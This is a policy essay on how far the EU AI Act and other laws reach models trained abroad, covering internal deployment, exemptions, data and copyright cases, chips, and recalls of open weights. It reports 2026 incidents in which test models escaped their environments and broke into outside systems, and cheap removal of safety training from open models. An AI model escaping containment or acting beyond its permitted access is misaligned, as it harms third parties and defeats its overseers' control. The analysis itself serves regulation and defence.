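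The company would also keep the withdrawn model's weights, the code, the researchers and everything they had learned from building it. It could still use the model in-house, which people in the industry call *internal deployment*. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives examples ranging from personnel and legal work to designing and training the next model.

A developer's best model is often not yet available to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

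Leaving the EU could even speed up training for a while. Suppose the invented company uses 60% of its chips to answer users and 40% for training and research. If a fifth of the work for users comes from the EU, leaving would free 12% of all its chips. Moving them to training and research would raise that share from 40% to 52%, a 30% increase. Over several years the effect would probably reverse, because the company would lose €2 billion a year in profit that it could have spent on new chips.

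The ordering state could instead tell the company to stop training, but the state's law would first have to cover the training run. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that the developer has not released and may never release. Even if the law did cover the training run, the *Lotus* rule would prevent the state from enforcing its order in Virginia.

### Duties that begin before release

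Some of the Act's duties start during training. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that providers of advanced models must deal with systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same starting point, according to PPC Land. They also give a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider expects it to. A developer that has booked the chips for a huge run knows the model will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

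The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is stricter. Signatories promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU's rules come to stopping a training run, though the developer makes the judgement itself.

Pistillo warns against treating these early duties as proof that the Act covers internal deployment. The duties apply to a *provider*, and the invented company may never become the successor's provider if it never places the successor on the market.

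Under that reading, the duties would apply only to models that eventually reached the market, so a developer that had not decided whether to release a model could not tell during training whether they applied. It could also erase a breach by cancelling the release. The notification rule would make little sense either, since it requires a company to act as a provider before it has placed the model on the market. A court might compromise by applying the duties during training whenever the developer plans to release the model in the EU, but that would still exclude a model the company built only for its own use.

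### How the Act might cover a model that nobody sells

Pistillo's main argument for covering such a model has three steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. The developer builds it into a system that can, for example, run code and search the company's files.
2. Under Article 3, a company puts a system *into service* when it supplies it for its "own use in the Union".
3. Under recital 97, once a provider puts its own system into service with its own model inside, the model counts as placed on the market.

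The second step requires someone in the EU to use the model. The argument would work fairly well if the hypothetical company gave the successor to programmers in a Paris office. If only programmers in California used it, a court would have to read "in the Union" very loosely to accept the argument.

The third step depends on a recital, one of the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. Article 2 covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer would argue that lawmakers left out the internal use of models on purpose. Pistillo suggests, more tentatively, that lawmakers may have thought recital 97 already covered internal use.

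Recital 97 also exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's FAQ, using a model for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU, counts as placing it on the market.

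It is hard to say when a research model becomes essential to developing a later one. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. A developer could argue that it would have built the later model anyway, only more slowly. That argument weakens as AI does more of the work, and it would fail for a product that the company's human staff could not have built on their own.

The EU could also rely on the "output used in the Union" rule, which covers systems that run abroad. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that runs a research system outside the EU and sends the results to its staff in the EU, who use them. The wording of Article 2 supports him, but the rule covers only systems, not models. To apply the systemic-risk duties, the Commission would still need to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

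The rule is even harder to apply to an accident. Recital 22 refers to output that the company *intends* people to use in the EU. If an experimental model in California broke into a server in Hamburg, somebody might describe the attack as output that took effect there, but nobody at the company would have intended it.

Covering internal general-purpose models does make sense as policy. If they were left out, the invented company could have duties for a simple internal program that sorts job applications but none for its most capable model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that systems kept in-house fall outside the Act. She notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in one of this summer's break-ins. The incident is a good reason for lawmakers to cover internal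 models, but a weaker reason for a court to find that they have already done so.

### The exemptions for research and testing

A definition and two exemptions support the developers' side. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO Agora, an online collection of AI laws, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research.

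Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting the work of building and testing a model until staff start using the finished system in their jobs. This fits the text well, because the article lists putting into service as one of the events that end the exemption. But the models in this year's incidents were still in testing, so they would have been exempt under this reading.

Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A model that breaks out of a simulation and attacks a real company does not fit this definition, because nobody planned a trial outside the simulation.

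Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued more broadly to MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. It does seem odd to describe an attack on a stranger's server as research. But even if the exemption has ended, the Commission must also show that the Act applied in the first place, and a model doesn't enter the EU market by breaking into a European computer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover such an agent.

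The exemption for scientific research is narrower. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it uses small quantities under controlled conditions. By this test, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model used to look for ways to use chips more efficiently for the next product would not.

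He acknowledges that chemistry is only a rough guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. The Commission has a firmer argument in the wording of Article 2(6), which requires scientific research to be the "sole purpose". A company that uses one model for both safety experiments and commercial programming could not rely on the exemption.

For the invented company's successor, the likely answer depends on who uses it and where:

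| Use of the successor | Does the Act cover the model? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing in Virginia, with a European release planned | Probably, for the duties on systemic risk | These duties start with pre-training |
| Training and testing in Virginia, with no release planned | Probably not | Article 2(8), and nobody uses it in the EU |
| Programming assistant for staff in California | Doubtful | It would have to be essential to a product sold in the EU |
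| Programming assistant for staff in Paris | Arguably | The company's own use in the EU |
| Screening European users' requests for the main chatbot | Very probably | It is essential to a service for people in the EU |

The Commission has a simpler argument when an internal version comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. It counts later stages of development as the same model, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that these stages include fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) by the original developer. The company would then arguably have placed the internal version on the market when it released the public one. This argument avoids most of the dispute about internal deployment, but it doesn't apply to a model from a new pre-training run.

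### What the Commission could do about an unreleased model

Under Article 93, the AI Office can restrict models that are already on sale in Europe. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market. He is wrong about models on sale, but nearly right about a model that has never been on the market, because there is no supply to restrict and nothing to withdraw.

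If the Act covered an unreleased model, the Commission could evaluate it and then request measures against a systemic risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these might include limits on the model's internet access until the developer had solved its safety problems. This would change how the company tested the model in Virginia but would not stop the training. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it, even though the model had earned nothing. The company would probably take the threat seriously only because it sells other models in the EU.

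The Commission may struggle even to examine such a model. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. A developer that thought the Act didn't cover its model could refuse an evaluation, risk a fine, and defend the refusal in court.

### The 2026 incidents and the Commission's questions

The dispute became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this summer that models being tested had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was soon in talks with both companies.

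On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, not just the two companies. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their special duties under Article 55.

In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report after OpenAI agents took over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. Soares also writes that the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in May, and that it failed to do so. In that incident, its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. If the Commission agrees that OpenAI had to report the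 May incident, it must already believe that the Act can apply during testing.

Its public position has been more cautious. It told MLex in September that internal use of a model, including the companies' testing, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a developer needs to know before it starts a test whether the duties apply.

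*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that in its first requests the AI Office asked companies, among other things, whether they ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. It isn't clear whether these reports describe new requests to the two companies in October or the August round.

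On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these could open in December or slip to January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Reuters story on the report the same day. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

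Under that theory, the Commission would not have to claim that the escaped models were on the market. It could argue instead that a company that sells models in the EU must also manage the risks of developing them. This argument is easiest to make if the escaped model was an early version of one the company later released in Europe, and much harder to make for the internal-only research model in OpenAI's report.

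Formal proceedings might never settle the Act's scope. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered binding commitments to improve containment and the Commission accepted them, no court would have to rule on it. If the Commission issued a fine instead, the company could appeal, and the EU courts might take years to decide.

### Making market access depend on training

A state that can't regulate a training run directly can bar the finished model from its market unless the developer trained it in a certain way. The EU does something similar with cosmetics. It bans the sale of products whose makers tested them on animals to meet EU safety rules, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies wherever the tests take place. A company may still test a shampoo on rabbits in another country, but it can't use the results to show that the shampoo is safe to sell in the EU.

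The AI Act's conditions for general-purpose models mostly require developers to document a training run. The data summary and technical documents, which also cover the energy used in training, can expose a developer to lawsuits or embarrassment, but the developer could complete them without changing the run. The duty to reduce systemic risks can change the run itself, for example by leading the developer to leave out data about dangerous viruses.

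China's conditions apply more directly to training data. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services to the public to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property in training. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. These rules can affect how developers train models for the Chinese public, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to change their training because neither company serves that public.

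The cost of a condition depends partly on when the developer learns of it. A developer that learns of a new data rule before pre-training can filter the data first, perhaps for a few million euros. After pre-training, it may have to choose between paying for another run and keeping the model out of the country that made the rule.

### Restricting local data

Data protection authorities have interfered with training more directly than anyone enforcing the AI Act. In 2024 X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok under a default setting. That August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in Dublin to stop it. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected from people in the EU and the European Economic Area between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made the commitment permanent, and the regulator ended the case.

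The Irish action limited the data used to train Grok but did not stop the training. X could still use posts from users outside the European Economic Area. The regulator did not announce any requirement to retrain versions of Grok that had already learned from the European posts. In April 2025 it opened a broader inquiry into whether training Grok on Europeans' posts was lawful.

Brazil took a similar step against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or be fined 50,000 reais (about €8,000) a day. Meta also turned off its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object, but Meta still could not use children's and teenagers' data.

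The fine was tiny for Meta, so the threat of a long dispute in one of its largest markets probably mattered more. The measure kept some data out of training for two months and changed the terms on which Meta could use the rest, but Meta could continue training in the United States throughout. A much longer pause in Europe ended the same way. In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request, and it went ahead in May 2025 with a new objection form.

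These authorities could act because the data came from accounts that X and Meta ran for local users. Most developers also collect text from public websites, and a scraper in Virginia can copy a Portuguese newspaper's site without any account or office in Portugal. The GDPR may still apply to the personal data in that text, but a regulator would find it much harder to see what the developer had copied or to check that the copying had stopped.

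European regulators can in theory go much further. After the Grok case, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for an opinion on AI training. In December 2024 the board answered that if a model was trained unlawfully on personal data, an authority might order the developer to erase the data set or the model itself.

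An order to delete a model's weights would go further than a withdrawal, because the developer would lose the model itself as well as the market. It would also be much harder to enforce against a US developer. European officials can confirm a withdrawal by checking whether people in Europe can still use the model, but they can't check every disk in the United States for a copy of the weights.

### Copyright and Getty Images v Stability AI

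Developers copy enormous numbers of texts and pictures to train a model, and many of these are under copyright. A copyright owner may still be unable to stop a training run through a foreign court, because copyright law is territorial. A British court applies British copyright law to copying in Britain, and the developer may have done all its copying elsewhere.

This defeated much of Getty Images' case in London. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

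Getty then relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy" into the UK. It argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it there would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an "article". But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about its watermark appearing in some generated images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

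A developer can therefore train a model in the United States and offer it in Britain without the training infringing British copyright, unless an appeal court disagrees about the weights. A court in Munich took a different view of weights a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that memorising them counted as reproducing them. On that view, a model on a Frankfurt server could be an unlawful copy in Germany even if the developer had trained it in Virginia. But the reasoning covers only works that a model has memorised, and the ruling was open to appeal.

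Recital 106 of the EU AI Act is meant to address the territorial limit on copyright law that hurt Getty's case, though it has no force in Britain. Article 53 requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly by respecting owners who have reserved their works from data mining. Under the recital, this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated purpose is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

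Suppose a French publisher posts a machine-readable notice on its website forbidding data mining, and the invented company copies the site in Virginia. French copyright law probably wouldn't apply to that copying, but the AI Act would still require the company to have a policy for finding and respecting such notices if it wanted to sell the model in the EU.

A developer could object that EU copyright law doesn't apply in Virginia, so a policy to comply with it need not cover copying there, and that a recital can't create a duty that the article lacks. The Commission would answer that the recital only explains what the policy in Article 53 must contain. The Commission seems to have the better argument, since a policy limited to copying inside the EU would achieve very little when developers train most of their models elsewhere.

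Even so, the publisher gets less from recital 106 than it would from a successful copyright claim. The Commission enforces Article 53, which doesn't entitle the publisher to damages. The article also requires a policy, which is easier to produce than a training set free of reserved works. Copyright can therefore lead developers to filter or license data for future runs, but it is unlikely to stop a run in the United States unless an American court orders the developer to stop.

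### Controlling data centres and chips

A state can stop a training run on its own territory by cutting off the data centre, or prevent one by refusing building permits or grid connections. The AI Act is a poor basis for this because of its research exemption, so the state would have to use its energy, planning or security laws.

Stopping the machines might not stop the project. Developers save a copy of the partly trained weights at regular intervals, in case a machine fails. If the company keeps a recent copy in Virginia, it can resume training from that copy and lose only the work done since it was saved.

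Suppose the invented company trains its next model over 90 days, with a tenth of the chips in a Frankfurt data centre. If German officials shut down that data centre after 45 days, the others can finish the remaining half of the work at 90% of the original speed. That would take 50 days instead of 45, plus the time needed to reorganise the run. If the whole run were in Frankfurt, the delay would depend on how quickly the company could find enough chips elsewhere, which might take months during a shortage. Afterwards, the company would be unlikely to train in Germany again.

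Some foreign states also control equipment needed to make the chips used for training in Virginia. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan use them to produce most of the chips for frontier AI. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China. If it also stopped ASML from selling and servicing machines for the factories that supply American developers, it could slow their training over several years, although the chips already in Virginia would keep running. Such a ban would also deprive European companies of new chips and provoke the United States, so a Dutch government would be very unlikely to impose one to enforce a restriction order against a single model.

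## Open weights that have already been downloaded

If the Commission requested a recall of the invented company's smaller open-weight model, the company could delete the download page the same afternoon but could do very little about the two million copies people had already downloaded.

### Why a developer can't switch off a copy

A downloaded model can run without the developer's servers. The download contains all the weights, and free third-party software can run them with or without an internet connection.

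This now applies to large models too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers. Compressed to half a byte per weight, which is common, the model takes up about 408 gigabytes and fits on one portable drive.

The developer can't see how a downloaded copy is used. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta has no access to what people type into a downloaded model from Llama, its older open family, or to the model's answers, unless people publish them or send them to Meta. A developer without that access couldn't tell whether a copy was running in a hospital or had gone unused for a year.

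A developer could distribute encrypted weights that work only with its own software, and have that software check online for authorization before running. But most people wouldn't call that an open-weight model, and a single user who extracted the weights could share them without the check.

Holders can also change their copies. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, with little loss of ability. The European Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that safeguards are easier to remove once a model is open.

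### How copies spread

Copies of a popular model spread within hours. Meta put Muse Spark Open on four download sites at once, including Hugging Face. The software company Unsloth posted a converted version the same day. Its page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, gives a single command that downloads and starts the model. Other users then post versions they have retrained for particular tasks. Some put the files on BitTorrent, a network in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

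A hosting site can find exact copies of a model by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But compressing or retraining a model changes the hash while leaving most of its abilities intact. To find modified versions, the site has to search by name, rely on reports or test suspicious files.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to them on 4chan. Meta sent removal requests to sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, but people kept sharing copies over BitTorrent. By mid-March, a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published software that ran LLaMA on a MacBook, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions. Stanford soon took down its online demonstration but left the code and training data up, so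 anyone with the weights could repeat the work. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, faced two removal attempts. The New York company Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down but soon withdrew the request. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to more than a thousand verified images of child abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the model's training images. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

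Runway deleted the model's Hugging Face page in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from that address stopped working until their owners entered a different one. Users had put up a mirror on Hugging Face, and hundreds of modified versions stayed available there and on other sites. Runway acted voluntarily, and no authority ordered the other sites to follow. A recall request to a single provider would have the same result, since only one publisher would be acting.

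### What an order can still stop

An ordering state has four main options once the weights are public:

| Order | Who carries it out | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End further releases and updates | The developer | New versions and technical support | Every existing copy |
| Remove or geoblock the files | Hosting sites | Easy new downloads | File sharing, foreign mirrors and downloads through VPNs |
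| Forbid companies to offer or use the model | Businesses in the territory | Products built on it and most office use | Private use, and use that a company doesn't know about |
| Ban paid hosting | Cloud companies and specialist hosts | Use by people without powerful computers | Foreign hosts, and people with their own hardware |

An order that stops updates can do harm. If the invented company discovered that a hidden phrase made its model leak a user's files, the order would prevent it from giving Europeans a corrected version. The Commission would do better to exempt safety fixes.

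Hosting sites can already geoblock weights. In *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Durner quotes a Hugging Face notice that Meta had disallowed EU downloads of certain Llama 3.2 models, which handle images as well as text. The smaller text-only models stayed available. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so French authorities could give it orders without American help, though they would need a law that covers the case. They would also have to decide whether the order covered only the developer's page or every modified version users had uploaded.

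A ban on paid hosting would matter most for large models. Few people own two high-end desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, so most users of Muse Spark Open will rent access. Meta named seven companies that offered it on the first day. One of them, Nebius, is Dutch (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*), so a Dutch authority could deal with it directly. The other six are American, so the authority would have to pressure their European customers instead.

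The same ban would have much less effect on Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta published in August. The compressed model takes up about 15 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

Companies mostly obey such bans because they hold licences, are audited and can be held liable. Private users face none of these pressures, and a recall under the AI Act may not even cover them. A state could make possession a crime, as the British government proposed in 2025 for AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, but police would usually find a copy only after seizing someone's computer for another reason. The state still could not enforce the ban against people in other countries, including any who want to use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

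### Two million downloads and one deleted page

Suppose the invented company's page was still getting 40,000 downloads a month when the Commission requested a recall. If the company deletes the page and half of the would-be downloaders find a mirror instead, the deletion prevents 20,000 downloads a month, or 240,000 a year. It does not affect the two million copies already downloaded.

The company also emails everyone who gave an address when they downloaded the model, and 100,000 of them delete it. If each download is one copy, 1.9 million remain. If each holder has only a one in 100,000 chance of reposting the file publicly, about 19 will. The chance that nobody does is roughly one in 180 million. Holders would have to delete 99% of the original 2 million copies to bring the chance of at least one new posting down to 18%.

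Download counts, however, are a poor measure of how many holders a model has. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a business whose servers fetch a model every time they start can add thousands of downloads. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, but a billion people can't have downloaded them. If the invented company's two million downloads came from only 200,000 holders, and none of them deleted the model, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one of them reposted it.

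Deleting the page has some value because it stops the company from presenting the model as a current product and makes casual users search elsewhere for a copy, which may be out of date or contain malicious software. A business that wants a supported model will probably choose another one.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from some duties. They don't need an EU representative, and they don't have to prepare technical documents for the AI Office or for companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that these duties remain because open weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

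To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a licence fails if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- requires an extra licence above a certain number of users;
- makes commercial users pay when academics don't.

Constantin says the exemption is built around Meta's policy of opening its weaker models and keeping its best ones closed. But Muse Spark Open may not qualify. Meta released it under "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. Glimmer is more likely to qualify because its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and share it.

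The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them private. For other models, the exemption removes only paperwork and the need for a representative. Article 93 contains no exception for open models, so the Commission could request the withdrawal or recall of the invented company's smaller open model.

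#### Modified versions

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the invented company trained its smaller model with 6 × 10^24 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 to meet that test. Removing the safety training takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person who posts an "uncensored" version would usually not be a provider, and the Commission could not send them an Article 93 request.

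The one-third figure is only an indication, though. The broader test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a model that can break into computer networks alters its systemic risk. It would still have to identify the person who removed them, who may have posted under a false name.

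### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence. Meta did this with the Llama models that handle images, after complaining in July 2024 about Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there get no rights to use those models. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain them.

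Meta explains in its FAQ what this means in practice:

- A US company may build a product on the models and sell it in the EU, and its European customers may use it.
- The US company may have programmers in its Paris office work on that product.
- An employee of the US company who lives in Lyon may use the models for work but not for a personal project.
- A German company may not build on the models, though its US affiliate may.

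The clause therefore prevents European companies from building on the models but doesn't keep the models out of Europe.

A developer remains the provider of a model inside another company's product, as with the Singapore firm's translation app, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU. Under the guidelines, the exclusion has to cover building the model into products meant for the EU market.

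Meta's clause seems to fail this test because its FAQ expressly permits such products. If a Texas company built a photo app on Llama 4 and launched it in Spain, Meta would probably be the provider of the model inside it.

The invented company could write a stricter clause prohibiting all use and distribution in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If the Texas company ignored the clause and launched the app anyway, it would become the provider, and the Commission would send any Article 93 request to it. The Texas company could withdraw its own app but would have no control over anyone else's copies of the model.

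The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the guidelines don't specify how a developer has to express the exclusion, and thinks this may leave an opening for developers that want to release models region by region. A sentence in the licence may not be enough if the download page stays open to Europeans, because the Commission counts uploading a model for download in the EU as placing it on the market. Geoblocking the page as well, as Hugging Face did for Meta, would make the exclusion much more convincing.

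A licence that shuts out Europeans also carries a risk for the developer. It can hardly count as free and open-source, because the Commission expects anyone interested to have access and gives discrimination by country of origin as an example of unfair treatment. If a court later decided that the exclusion was too weak, the invented company would be the provider after all and would not have the open-source exemption from paperwork.

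Once people have downloaded the files, a licence clause works only on those who read it carefully. A bank in Munich would have its lawyers check the terms and would choose another model. A student there probably wouldn't read the terms, and to enforce them the developer would have to find the student and go to court.

### How capable the open models are

The choice of American open-weight models improved on 1 December, when Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks. Customers can use it through Amazon's cloud or download it from Hugging Face and run it on their own machines (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

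Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Ergo 177 days, or about six months, behind the best closed models on 3 December. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open models from any country have trailed by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete. The gap used to be much wider. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

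These averages hide large differences between tasks. In Amazon's published results, Ergo solved 74.2% of problems in the DeepSWE programming test, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test of scientific work, it scored 21.3%, against 67.9% for Astra. A regulator worried about one danger, such as help with making viruses, would need to test for it rather than rely on a general figure of six months.

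The gap also exists partly because some developers choose not to publish their best weights. Constantin reports that in October Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, cited safety and capabilities as reasons the company would generally not open its most powerful models. A developer with different commercial interests could close the gap in a day by publishing its best weights.

If the Commission made the invented company withdraw its main model because of its hacking ability, Europeans might be able to download an open model with similar abilities four to six months later. Removing an American open model would achieve even less while a better Chinese one was available. The Chinese model Kimi beats Ergo on most of the public tests in Amazon's comparison.

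### Acting before release

Regulators could act before the weights are public. The European Commission says developers of models with systemic risk may have to assess and reduce that risk before an open release, because the measures are harder to apply afterwards.

For the invented company, that would mean training away the model's safeguards, as an attacker eventually would, and then testing whether the model could break into a copy of a hospital network. If it could, the company might leave the relevant material out of the training data, or offer the model only as a hosted service. It could also host the model for six months and then publish the weights if nothing went wrong. During that time, the company could correct the model, and outsiders would look for faults it had missed.

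A foreign government has limited power to stop an American developer from releasing open weights. The European Commission can threaten the developer's European sales, which matters if the developer also sells a hosted model there. But a developer with no European business could post the weights in the United States and exclude the EU in the licence, and copies would reach Europe within the hour. Only the US government could reliably stop an American release, and Mozilla reports that it debated a ban on open models this summer and decided against one.

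A government can also do harm by being too cautious. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from an open model on their phones without a signal, which a hosted model couldn't provide. But models small enough for a phone are unlikely to come near the threshold for systemic risk, so the example is a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against testing the largest models first.

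### Accepting the spread and hardening defences

The other response is to assume that attackers will get the weights and to make their attacks fail. An October report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, shows why this is urgent. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, used such fixes in the Firefox browser to write working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each and with only one click needed from the victim.

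A recall of GLM 5.3 wouldn't take the model away from anyone who already had it. Firefox's developers can do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update, or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready.

Open models trail closed ones by some months, and in that time defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them. If the gap is four months, a hospital that installs updates within two weeks gets most of the benefit, while one that takes six months gets almost none. Many hospitals are slow because they can't easily take medical equipment out of service.

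Hardening works much less well when there is nothing to patch. If a model helped people make a dangerous virus, governments would need checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, better detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production. These take years to build, so the case for acting before release is much stronger for that kind of danger. It is too late to do that for fake nude images, because adequate image generators have been on people's own computers since 2022. Governments have to rely on getting platforms to remove such images and prosecuting the people who make them.
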